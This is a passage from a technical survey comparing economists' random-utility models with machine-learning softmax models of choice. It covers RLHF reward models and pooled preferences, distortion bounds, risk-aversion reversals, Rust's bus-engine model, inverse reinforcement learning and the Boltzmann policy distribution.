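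This can happen even when the raters don't differ. In a data set that Anthropic released in 2022, raters compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on only the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks. The figure was 4% for the model trained on only the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for the model trained on both.

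### How far the result can fall from average utility

No method can always recover average utility from anonymous pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always choose what they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility can be lost as a result when each person follows her own softmax rule. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility any outcome could achieve, divided by the average utility of the outcome the method selects, in the worst case over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1.

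Some distortion is unavoidable because users with different tastes can split their votes evenly on every pair of responses even when one response has a higher average utility. For example, with β = 5, suppose 11.2% of users give one special response utility 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 88.8% give the special response 0 and the others 0.05. Against any other response, the minority chooses the special one 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 43.8% of the time, which averages to 50%. The other responses also tie with each other, so the votes don't reveal which response is special, although its average utility is 0.112 and that of the others is 0.044. If there are many responses, a method that relies on these votes can only guess, and it will usually pick one with about 40% of the special response's average utility.

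When each user provides one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. Distortion gets worse as people become less noisy. A noisy person who chooses one response 60% of the time and another 90% of the time reveals how much she likes each, while a perfectly consistent person only reveals which she prefers.

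RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour, the model selects the response with the highest Borda count. The worst-case distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, and for large β it is at least about β. With the usual penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare two responses with a third that the trained model can hardly ever give. The rewards then reflect how each of the two compares with the third, although the model has to choose between the two.

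Gölz and colleagues also show that one method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches the minimum with or without that penalty. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. In the colour example, it would choose blue. Even so, its guarantee allows average utility to be several times lower than it could have been. All these figures are worst cases over invented populations, so they don't show how much real chatbots lose by pooling.

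### The sign estimator and its limits

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting how tastes can vary. They assume that individual utilities are symmetric around the population average, so that for every user who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Two responses with equal average utility then split the votes evenly, and otherwise the majority favours the one with the higher average. The *sign estimator* picks the reward function that agrees with as many of the observed choices as possible, regardless of how much the rewards differ. It needs no information about who made each choice.

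This assumption covers the mixed logit with normally distributed weights, the form economists use most. Pooling can still go wrong when the assumption holds. Suppose half the users put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on brevity, and the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on brevity. The average weights are then 1 on detail and 0 on brevity. The second group has weaker tastes and so has more influence on the pooled fit, which gives brevity a positive weight almost a quarter as large as the weight on detail. With enough data, the sign estimator would give brevity no weight.

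Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated users, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each user was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted taste weights to each user and treated the average as the truth. Standard RLHF fitting produced weights at an angle of 63° from the true average, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle to just under 42°. The share of pairs that the fitted reward misranked fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. These users' tastes didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation of it.

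It also did better than an approach closer to mixed logit, which used records of who had made each choice to sort users into groups and fit a reward to each group. Using two groups worked better than pooling all users, but three or five groups did worse than two, possibly because each group had too little data.

The sign estimator doesn't fix the two-type example, because the tastes in it are far from symmetric, with the majority type 3.3 above the average and the minority 7.7 below it. The population still chooses the response 51.2% of the time, so the sign estimator also ranks the response above the alternative. It needs a lot of data, too. Aouad and colleagues' bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many choices.

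Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that assigns each response a distribution of utilities, which is wide when raters disagree about it. The method doesn't need symmetry, but it doesn't try to recover the average either. A developer can score responses by the bottom of the distribution, which penalises those that some raters would strongly dislike. Using the lowest 1% cut the share of jailbreaks for which the reward model preferred the harmful answer from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring this way would protect the minority in the two-type example, but it would also let any small group with extreme views come close to vetoing a response.

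Other proposals collect more information from each rater. Shirali and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each person are enough to correct part of the error, but not all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking each rater about three responses at a time. Estimating a correlated probit also requires three-way comparisons. Gölz and colleagues note that if each person answered every question many times, a developer could recover everyone's utilities and average them.

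Repeating a choice is a poor way to measure strong preferences, however. A user who values a response at −10 would choose it over the alternative only once in about 22,000 tries, so in practice she would be indistinguishable from a user at −15. Comparing the response with something she dislikes almost as much would be more efficient. Against an option both users value at −8, she would choose the response 12% of the time, and the user at −15 would choose it 0.1% of the time.

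## Do the models agree about who is more averse to risk?

One person's tastes can also vary, so an investor may be bold one day and cautious the next. A modeller of risky choice can therefore add noise either to the utility of each option or to the person's risk aversion.

In the Boltzmann rule and the standard logit, each option's expected utility is computed from one fixed utility function, and the noise enters afterwards. In a *random-parameter model*, the noise is in the utility function itself. The person draws a degree of risk aversion, computes expected utilities with it, and takes the best option without error. Both kinds are random-utility models, and the random-parameter model is roughly a mixed logit without the Gumbel shocks, but they can predict different behavior for a cautious person.

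### A cautious person who gambles more

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or an even chance of $2 or $10. Economists often describe her attitude to risk with *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA), where the utility of an amount x is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or log x when γ = 1. At γ = 0 she cares only about the average payoff, and a higher γ makes her more cautious. She is indifferent between the two options at γ ≈ 0.65.

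The table gives the probability that she gambles. The softmax column uses β = 1. In the random-parameter column, her γ on each occasion is the value in the first column plus a draw from the standard logistic distribution.

| γ | Sure amount she values as much as the gamble | Expected utility of the gamble minus that of $5 | Gambles, softmax | Gambles, random-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | +1.000 | 73% | 66% |
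| 0.65 | $5.00 | 0.000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | $3.82 | −0.129 | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | $2.77 | −0.045 | 49% | 9% |

At γ = 3 she would swap the gamble for any sure amount above $2.77, yet the softmax rule predicts that she turns down a sure $5 almost half the time. This happens because the CRRA formula shrinks the differences between utilities as γ rises. The gap in utility between $2 and $10 is 8 at γ = 0 and 0.12 at γ = 3, so noise of a fixed size has a much larger effect on her choice. The random-parameter model doesn't have this problem, because she gambles only when her γ that day is below 0.65, which becomes less likely as her usual γ rises.

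*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester 2015, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2018) shows that the example is typical. The result covers pairs of gambles in which people below some level of risk aversion prefer one and people above it prefer the other. For every such pair, if the shocks are independent and identically distributed and utility is CRRA, the model predicts that above some level of γ, more risk-averse people are more likely to choose the riskier gamble. The same is true of CARA (constant absolute risk aversion), the other standard formula, under which adding a fixed sum to every payoff doesn't change a person's preferences.

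In the example, the turning point is at γ ≈ 1.3. An analyst who fixed β at 1 and watched someone take the sure $5 every time would estimate that person's γ at about 1.3, however cautious they were. If they gambled 47.2% of the time, γ = 1 and γ = 1.82 would fit equally well. Larger payoffs make the problem worse by moving the turning point closer to the point of indifference. Even writing the same payoffs in cents, with β still at 1, lowers the turning point to about 0.8.

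Choices over time have a similar problem. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, someone who receives $15,000 a year can have her income raised to $20,000 in year 5 or to $21,000 in year 10. She should prefer to wait if she discounts the future by less than about 4% a year. With noise on the discounted totals, the probability of waiting falls as the discount rate rises to 19%, then increases again. Waiting costs her $1,042 in present value at 19% but only $554 at 50%, because at that rate she hardly cares about either raise. Experiments usually offer payoffs sooner than this, and for those the turning point is at unrealistically high discount rates.

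### How much does it distort estimates?

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted two models, one with noise on expected utility and the other a random-parameter model, to data from an experiment in which 253 Danes chose between pairs of lotteries. A typical pair had one lottery that paid 4,500 or 50 kroner and another that paid 2,500 or 1,000, with the same chance of the higher prize in each. Assuming that everyone had the same risk aversion γ, they estimated it at 0.66 with the first model and 0.75 with the second. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The estimated discount rates were almost the same, at 27% and 26%.

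They read the lower estimates of risk aversion as biased. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, object that nobody knows the true values, and that a fixed γ and the average of a varying γ are different quantities. Conte and Hey also simulated 1,000 data sets from each fitted model. Each model recovered its own γ almost exactly, so the non-monotonic curve didn't prevent accurate estimates when the data covered many different questions. When the random-parameter model generated the data with γ = 0.75, the model with noise on expected utility gave an estimate of 0.68. When the model with noise on expected utility generated the data with γ = 0.66, the random-parameter model gave 0.70.

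In these simulations, fitting the wrong model distorts the estimate in either direction. If the noise were really on expected utility, the random-parameter estimate from the real data should have been near 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.015, but it was 0.75. If the random-parameter model were true, the estimate from the model with noise on expected utility should have been near 0.68, and it was 0.66. The real estimates are closer to the second case, but this is weak evidence because the simulations gave all 253 people the same γ and the same amount of noise.

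Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, dropped that assumption and estimated γ separately for each of the 253 people. When they put noise on expected utility and gave everyone the same β, the estimates were all compressed between −1 and 1. Giving each person her own β changed the estimates by more than 0.2 for 164 people and made them similar to those of the random-parameter model. The random-parameter model gave similar estimates whether or not people shared a noise level.

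Keffert and Schweizer compared ten specifications and concluded that only noise on expected utility with a common β should be avoided. None of the others clearly fitted best. When each person had their own noise level, noise on expected utility fitted 99 people best and the random-parameter model fitted 102 best, with some ties.

### What β is doing

Fitting a separate β to each person helps because β rescales that person's utilities. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, fitted a logit to each of 53 people who had answered 500 lottery questions with prizes from £0 to £150. The fitted β rose steadily with caution, by about 69-fold for each extra unit of γ. A simple explanation is that more cautious people's CRRA utilities are much closer together, and a high β stretches them back out. If β were read as a measure of rationality, the same fits would imply that cautious people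 are enormously more rational.

The conversion is only right for payoffs near those in the experiment. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) illustrates this with two people whose noise is normally distributed. Anne has γ = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has γ = 0.3 and a variance of 1. Given a choice between a certain $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%, as we would expect from her higher γ. If every payoff triples, Anne takes the safe option 62% of the time and Bob 65%. Under CRRA, tripling the payoffs multiplies every utility gap by 3^(1−γ), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so the effect of noise on his choices shrinks much more than on hers.

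Whatever noise levels an analyst gives two people, the model predicts that the more cautious one will gamble more at some stakes. Sung and Wincelberg prove that a reversal also occurs if each person's noise has its own shape, and even if the noise varies from one menu to another, provided that similar menus have similar noise. A reversal is unavoidable when the ratio of the less cautious person's curvature (the second derivative of utility) to the more cautious person's grows without limit, as it does for any two CRRA or CARA functions. The ratio stays bounded if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same two CRRA functions and people differ only in the weights. An analyst could therefore keep the softmax rule and change the utility function.

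Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, conclude from simulations that the problem is less serious. If all the questions in a study involve utilities on the same scale, estimating β together with γ compensates for it. Distortions can arise when the scale varies between groups of questions and the analyst imposes a single noise level, but allowing a few different levels removes them. This is reassuring about estimates from a well-designed experiment, but less so about predictions for much larger stakes, which are the subject of Sung and Wincelberg's theorem.

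### Rescaling utility within each choice

Wilcox had pointed out the problem before Apesteguia and Ballester, and proposed *contextual utility* as a solution. It divides the difference in expected utility by the utility range of the menu, from the worst payoff on offer to the best:

P(gamble) = F( β · (E[u(gamble)] − E[u(safe)]) / (u(best) − u(worst)) )

where F turns the scaled difference into a probability, with the logistic curve giving a logit. The idea comes from perception experiments, in which people confuse two tones more often when the whole set of tones covers a wider range. Wilcox assumes that people likewise judge a lottery against the range of payoffs in front of them.

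In the $5 example the range is 8 at γ = 0 and 0.12 at γ = 3. With β = 8, which keeps the prediction for γ = 0 at 73%, the person gambles 21% of the time at γ = 1.5 and 5% at γ = 3. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change these percentages. Wilcox found that contextual utility also predicted choices better than the alternatives, including the random-parameter model, in Hey and Orme's data on repeated gambles.

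Contextual utility guarantees the right order when two lotteries have the same average payoff, one is more spread out than the other, and the menu has only three possible payoffs. With more payoffs, it can fail. Keffert and Schweizer give the example of a choice between a lottery that pays 4 or 7 and one that pays 2, 3, 8 or 10, with equal chances in each. With β = 8, the probability of taking the safer lottery rises to 89.4% at about γ = 5.5, then falls towards 88.1% as γ increases further. This failure is much smaller than the softmax rule's in the $5 example.

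Keffert and Schweizer also question whether more cautious people should always be more likely to choose the safer lottery. Suppose one lottery pays $200 or $1,000 with equal chance, and the other replaces the $1,000 with an even chance of $800 or $1,200. Every risk-averse person prefers the first. But an extremely cautious person thinks almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is $200 in both, so she is nearly indifferent. To make the second lottery as good as the first, we would have to add about $3.40 to each of its payoffs for someone with γ = 1, but only about 50 cents for someone with γ = 3. If small differences in value lead to noisier choices, the extremely cautious person's choices here should be noisier than a moderately cautious person's.

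They propose adding the noise to these sums of money, so that each option's score depends on how much money would make it as good as the best one. With β = 1 per dollar, the person in the $5 example then gambles 73% of the time at γ = 0, 30% at γ = 1.5 and 15% at γ = 3.

### Where random-parameter models fail

The random-parameter model does not account for how much better one option is than another. It predicts that someone offered a sure $5 or a sure $4.90 takes the $5 every time, because every value of γ ranks it higher. The softmax rule with γ = 0 and β = 1 predicts a 47.5% chance that she takes the $4.90. People rarely take the smaller amount, but some do. In the Danish experiment, three participants did so every time a question offered two sure amounts.

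A dominated choice has probability zero under the random-parameter model, so observing even one rules out every distribution of γ. Analysts therefore add a *tremble*, a small probability that the person chooses at random or presses the wrong button. Wilcox also adds a tremble to the logit, but because the logit predicts far too many dominated choices without special treatment.

In random-parameter models, trembles also have to account for any choice of a riskier lottery with the same average payoff. If a person only draws values of γ above zero, she never takes an even chance of $2 or $10 over a sure $6 without a tremble. Sung and Wincelberg conclude that these models can't be used to study how strongly different people lean towards the safer option in such pairs, since the predicted probability of choosing it is 100% for everyone who is risk-averse.

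The random-parameter model does better when the chances of winning shrink. Suppose the person with γ = 0 faces the $5 choice again, but now has a three-in-four chance of getting nothing whichever option she picks. This cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter of what it was, so the softmax rule predicts that she gambles 56% of the time instead of 73%. The random-parameter model's prediction doesn't change, because any expected-utility function ranks the two options as it did before. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses the general version, *random expected utility*, in which the whole utility function is random.

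The difference matters to experimenters because the common ratio effect, a shift in choices when the chances of winning shrink, is classic evidence against expected utility. Noise alone can also produce a shift, which Wilcox calls a "false common ratio effect". Noise on expected utility can move the share towards 50% but can't turn a majority into a minority, so a reversal of the majority would still count as evidence against expected utility with this kind of noise.

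Random-parameter models are also harder to fit when several tastes vary at once. If only γ varies, the analyst just needs the value of γ at which the person is indifferent. If several parameters vary, Conte and Hey note that the analyst has to find a surface of indifference points and the probability on each side of it.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, compared the models on the pooled choices of 87 people between pairs of lotteries. For each model, they calculated the largest share of the data that it could have generated. The share was 51% for a single fixed ranking without noise, 68% for a fixed ranking with trembles, 74% for the softmax rule and 78% for random risk aversion with CRRA utility. The softmax rule had a lower share than random risk aversion even though it allowed any utility for each lottery, not just those given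 by the CRRA formula. But pooling favours a model in which risk aversion varies, since the 87 people presumably differed in how cautious they were, so the comparison can't show whether any one person's risk aversion changes from choice to choice.

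## How do the models treat a sequence of actions?

Driving to work involves a series of choices. Each choice changes which options come next, so a commuter has to judge an option partly by where it leads. If her choices are noisy, a model also has to specify whether she accounts for the noise in her later choices.

Both traditions describe such chains as *Markov decision processes*. At each step the person is in a *state*, such as a particular junction, and takes an action. The action brings a *reward*, which is the utility of that step, and leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. Without noise, the *Bellman equation* works out the value of each action from the value of the state it leads to:

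Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) = max Q(s, a)

r is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one.

### Three ways to add noise to a plan

The *optimal-value model* computes Q as above and applies the softmax rule to it in each state. The chooser makes noisy choices but values each option as if all her later choices would be perfect. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this model to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method for inferring rewards.

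The *soft Bellman equation* also applies the softmax rule in each state, but it replaces the maximum with the menu value from earlier sections:

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp( β · Q(s, a) )

The chooser now expects new shocks at every later step and expects to benefit from them.

The *path model* doesn't divide the journey into steps. It makes the probability of a whole path proportional to exp(β × total reward).

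Suppose the commuter can take road A, which goes straight to the office, or road B, which leads to a river with two bridges. All rewards are zero, β = 1, and there is no discounting.

| Model | Value of reaching the river | Road A | Road B | Each bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Soft Bellman | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Path | not used | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

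Under the optimal-value model, a route becomes less likely the more forks it passes through, even if it is as good as the others. Rawat and Rust call this *label bias*. The soft Bellman equation avoids it because the value of the river includes the value of having two bridges to choose from. The probabilities in the table don't depend on β, because the river's value is (log 2)/β and the softmax rule multiplies it by β.

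Two thirds is a sensible prediction if conditions on one bridge are unrelated to conditions on the other. If the bridges stand side by side and share their traffic, the prediction is wrong for the same reason as in the red and blue bus example.

The soft Bellman equation also assumes that the commuter benefits from her later noise. If one of the bridges is slower, with reward −1, the river offers the same options as the earlier menu, worth 0 and −1. The soft Bellman equation gives the river a value of 0.31, as if the shocks were tastes, and she takes road B 58% of the time. If she foresees that she will sometimes drive over the slow bridge by mistake, the river is worth −0.27 to her, and she takes road B only 43% of the time. The optimal-value model ignores her later noise, so the river is worth 0 and she takes road B 50% of the time.

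### When the path model and the soft Bellman equation agree

The soft Bellman equation and the path model give the same probabilities when actions have deterministic results and there is no discounting. Under the soft Bellman equation, the probability of an action is exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the action's reward plus the value of the next state. When we multiply these probabilities along a path, the value of each intermediate state cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The path's probability is therefore the exponential of β times its total reward, divided by a constant that is the same for every path.

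We therefore can't tell from a driver's choices whether they decide at each junction, expecting new shocks later, or pick a whole route before setting out. With discounting, the two models differ slightly. In the example with all rewards zero, a discount factor of δ = 0.9 would lower the soft Bellman probability of road B from 67% to 65%. A nested logit with the bridges in one nest and λ = 0.9 gives the same probability.

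Chance can separate the models much further. Suppose road A has reward 0, and road B now has a level crossing instead of the river. The barrier is up half the time, for a reward of 2, and down otherwise, for a reward of −2. The soft Bellman equation averages the two outcomes to 0, so at β = 1 she takes road B half the time. The path model multiplies the probability of each outcome by its exponential, which gives road B a weight of

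½ · e² + ½ · e^(−2) ≈ 3.76

against 1 for road A. She would then take road B 79% of the time. The path model also implies that the barrier is up on 98% of the days she takes road B, although she has no influence on it. It treats lucky outcomes as if she could choose them, which makes people look fond of risk.

### Rust's bus engines

The soft Bellman equation entered economics through Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). The paper modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's teaching notes on the model, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. A new engine costs money now but saves on running costs later.

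Without noise, the model would predict that Zurcher always does the same thing at the same mileage, and a single exception would refute it. Rust therefore added a Gumbel shock to the reward of each option every month. The shocks stand for whatever Zurcher could observe and the analyst couldn't, such as a strange sound from the engine. With them, each month's choice follows a random-utility model. Economists call the general approach *dynamic discrete choice*.

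A simplified version of Zurcher's problem shows how much the treatment of the future matters. Suppose a fresh engine has a 10% chance of wearing out each month, and Zurcher has no decision to make until it does. He can then either keep the worn engine for another month, at a cost of 1, or pay 3 for a new one that is ready the next month. With δ = 0.9, β = 1 and shocks that average zero, the soft Bellman equation gives a worn engine a value of −3.87 and a fresh one −1.83. Keeping the worn engine is then worth −1 − 0.9 × 3.87 ≈ −4.48 and replacing it is worth −3 − 0.9 × 1.83 ≈ −4.65, so each month he has a 46% chance of replacing a worn engine.

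Suppose an analyst knows all these numbers except the price of a new engine and sees Zurcher replace 46% of worn engines each month.

| What the analyst assumes about Zurcher | Inferred price of an engine |
|---|---|
| He ignores the future | 1.2 |
| Soft Bellman equation | 3.0 |
| Optimal-value model | 5.9 |

A model in which Zurcher ignores the future would estimate too low a replacement price, because only a low price could explain why he replaces so many engines. The optimal-value model estimates too high a price. Under the soft Bellman equation, Zurcher benefits from being able to choose each month whether to replace a worn engine. The optimal-value model leaves out this benefit, so a worn engine looks much worse, and only a high price could explain why he keeps so many of them.

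To fit the model to real data, Rust used a *nested fixed point* algorithm. An outer loop tries different sets of costs, and for each set an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the probability of the observed choices. The inner loop is slow because the work per step can grow with the cube of the number of states.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid most of this work. With Gumbel shocks centred on zero, an option's average shock when people choose it is −(1/β) · log P, where P is its choice probability. For example, if β = 1, an option that people choose 5% of the time has an average shock of about 3 when they choose it. The analyst can therefore measure how often people take each action in each state, and use these frequencies to compute the value of the future without first solving for the best policy. The estimates are less precise because they inherit errors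 in the measured frequencies.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same formulas from a different question. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out to learn a driver's goals from the routes she takes. An observer can measure features of those routes, such as the average distance on motorways and number of turns, but many patterns of driving have the same averages. Among these, Ziebart and colleagues chose the pattern with the highest entropy, because choosing any other would mean assuming something the data don't show. Jeon and colleagues later gave the same reason for a single choice. The result is the path model, with a total reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

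The path model was tested on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the optimal-value model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The path and optimal-value models differed more in the probability they gave to the drivers' actual routes, which was typically almost three times as high under the path model. The results support taking later forks into account, but they aren't evidence that drivers foresee their own noise, because the path model and the soft Bellman equation make the same predictions on a road map.

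Rawat and Rust explain that the 2008 method works for problems without chance. With chance, the entropy of the paths includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's actions, which produces the apparent fondness for risk in the level crossing example. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions. Maximising causal entropy while matching the observed features gives the softmax rule in each state, with values from the soft Bellman equation, as in Rust's model.

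Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence step by step. For a single menu, an entropy bonus gives the same choice probabilities and the same menu value as Gumbel shocks centred on zero. Both models therefore give each state the same value, and so give the same value to the actions that lead there. In the toy example, the entropy bonus and the average shock of the option Zurcher picks are both worth 0.69 a month when the engine is worn. Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the models.

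The models still differ in how they explain the person's behaviour. In Rust's model, Zurcher never randomises, and his choices look random only because the analyst can't see the shocks. In the maximum-entropy model, the randomness is either a cautious guess by the observer or something the person wants. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy. They note that Matějka and McKay's derivation from the cost of information covers only a single choice, and that extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned so far. Pitis treats the soft Bellman equation as a design choice that makes an artificial agent value having options.

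### What a sequence reveals about rewards

Choices from a single menu reveal utilities up to a constant and a scale, but choices in a sequence reveal much less about rewards, even if the analyst knows β, δ and how states change. This is because choice probabilities in a state determine only the differences between the Q values there, and each Q value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows.

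Kang shows exactly how large the ambiguity is. We can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change every reward to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δ · E[Φ(s′)]

without changing the choice probabilities anywhere. The person gains Φ on reaching a state, but the reward for the action that brought her there was lower by the same amount. Applying this to the bus example, with Φ = 2 for a worn engine and 0 for a fresh one, gives the second row of the table.

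| | Run a fresh engine | Keep a worn engine | Replace it | Replacement rate now | Rate if engines wear out five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | −1 | −3 | 46% | 29% |
| Altered rewards | −0.18 | −0.8 | −1 | 46% | 46% |

Both sets of rewards fit Zurcher's behaviour perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about what he would do if the engines were of lower quality. Under the original rewards, he would replace fewer worn engines, because a new one would soon wear out too. His behaviour would hardly change under the altered rewards.

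Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor* or normalising action, in every state. All the other rewards then follow from the choice probabilities. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust are more cautious, and the table supports them. An analyst with the wrong anchor would still fit the data perfectly, but could get both the rewards and the forecast wrong.

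The ambiguity matters less when a robot only has to copy an expert in the same surroundings, because any of the equivalent rewards will do, but it matters once the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to imitate an expert and then disabled two of its legs. A method that only matched the expert's behaviour failed completely. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to separate the reward from the value of what follows, found a reward that let the robot learn a new way to crawl. This separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone and nothing in the environment is random. Kang notes that training must also reach an exact optimum and that there must be enough connections between states.

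Observing the same agent in two environments can also help. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this identifies the agent's rewards up to a constant if the environments differ enough in how states change. In the toy example, seeing how often Zurcher replaced the lower-quality engines would rule out one row of the table.

The two literatures have recently started to borrow each other's methods:

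- Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine Hotz and Miller's shortcut with *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of the future directly from observed moves between states, so the analyst doesn't need a model of how states change.
- Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to study readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to go on. They take the anchor from economics, and assume that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on.

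Rawat and Rust warn that methods like these, which learn from observed moves between states, assume that people correctly anticipate what tends to happen next. If readers expect the next chapter to be better than it usually is, the method will overestimate how much they enjoy reading.

### Noise that lasts

In all the models so far, the noise is independent at every step. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people's deviations are more consistent than that. Suppose someone can walk to work by three routes, and route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. Most of us would predict route A on the fifth day. If the observer already knows that she wants a short walk, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B, because it treats the first four days as independent mistakes.

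Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to policies instead of actions or paths. In their model, a person draws one policy at the start, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward), and keeps it. An observer begins with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts, so past actions help predict later ones.

The prediction also depends on how the model weights policies before it takes rewards into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a parameter α, and a low α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. For two equally good routes and α = 0.2, seeing someone take route A once raises the predicted probability that she takes it again from 50% to 86%, and seeing her take it four times raises the probability to 95%. With α = 1, the figures are 67% and 83%, while the ordinary Boltzmann rule would stay at 50% in both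 cases.

A distribution over all possible policies is too complicated to compute exactly, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Each list defines one policy, and the training rewards policies that do well while keeping them diverse. They then sample 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network on these games to predict a player's next action from her earlier ones. This requires knowing people's reward function, but no data from them.

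The policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about three minutes. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing the same layouts. Of the two values of α tested, 0.2 gave better predictions in every layout, which supports the assumption that players are consistent.

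The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model can score well by always predicting "stay". A version of the policy distribution that ignored rewards did well for this reason. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann model improved and the version without rewards did poorly. The full policy distribution still predicted better than the Boltzmann model.

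Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside a simulated human. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, even though the main advantage of the policy distribution is that it adapts to the individual. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with a memory may have been harder to train.

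They expect their model to improve reward inference as well, but leave that to future work. Lasting noise does change what an observer should infer. Suppose an observer doesn't know the commuter's tastes, and considers it equally likely that route A is better by 1 or that route B is. With β = 1 and fresh noise each day, the observer should be 98% sure that she prefers A after seeing her take it four days in a row. If she chose once by the softmax rule and then repeated her choice out of habit, the observer learns no more from four days than from one, and should be only 73% sure.

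The policy distribution leads to a less cautious conclusion because it weights each policy by its total reward, and a worse habit earns 4 less over four days. If she nearly always does the same thing in the same state, the belief is again 98%. The model allows for habits when it predicts actions, but when it infers rewards it can treat a habit as strong evidence of a preference.

Economists face the same problem with shocks that persist. If Zurcher hears a rattle in March, he will probably hear it in April too, but Rust's model assumes that, given the bus's mileage, April's shocks are unrelated to March's. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say economists adopted it to keep the computation manageable. If shocks persist, this month's shock helps predict next month's, so it becomes part of the state. Because the analyst never sees that shock, they have to average over every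 history of shocks that could have produced the observed choices.

Reich (2018) estimates models with persistent shocks by integrating over the shocks one step at a time. Imai et al. (2009) and Norets (2009) simulate the shocks together with the unknown parameters, which also lets them drop the Gumbel assumption. Rawat and Rust still consider estimation with persistent shocks burdensome.

In an economist's model, a lasting shock is part of the reward, so Zurcher is right to act on the rattle. Laidlaw and Dragan fix the reward in advance, so in their model a lasting departure from the best policy is a mistake. An analyst who sees a commuter take the longer route every day could use either model to predict tomorrow's route, but only Laidlaw and Dragan's would give the analyst a reason to suggest the shorter one.

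## Which fields use which model, and why?

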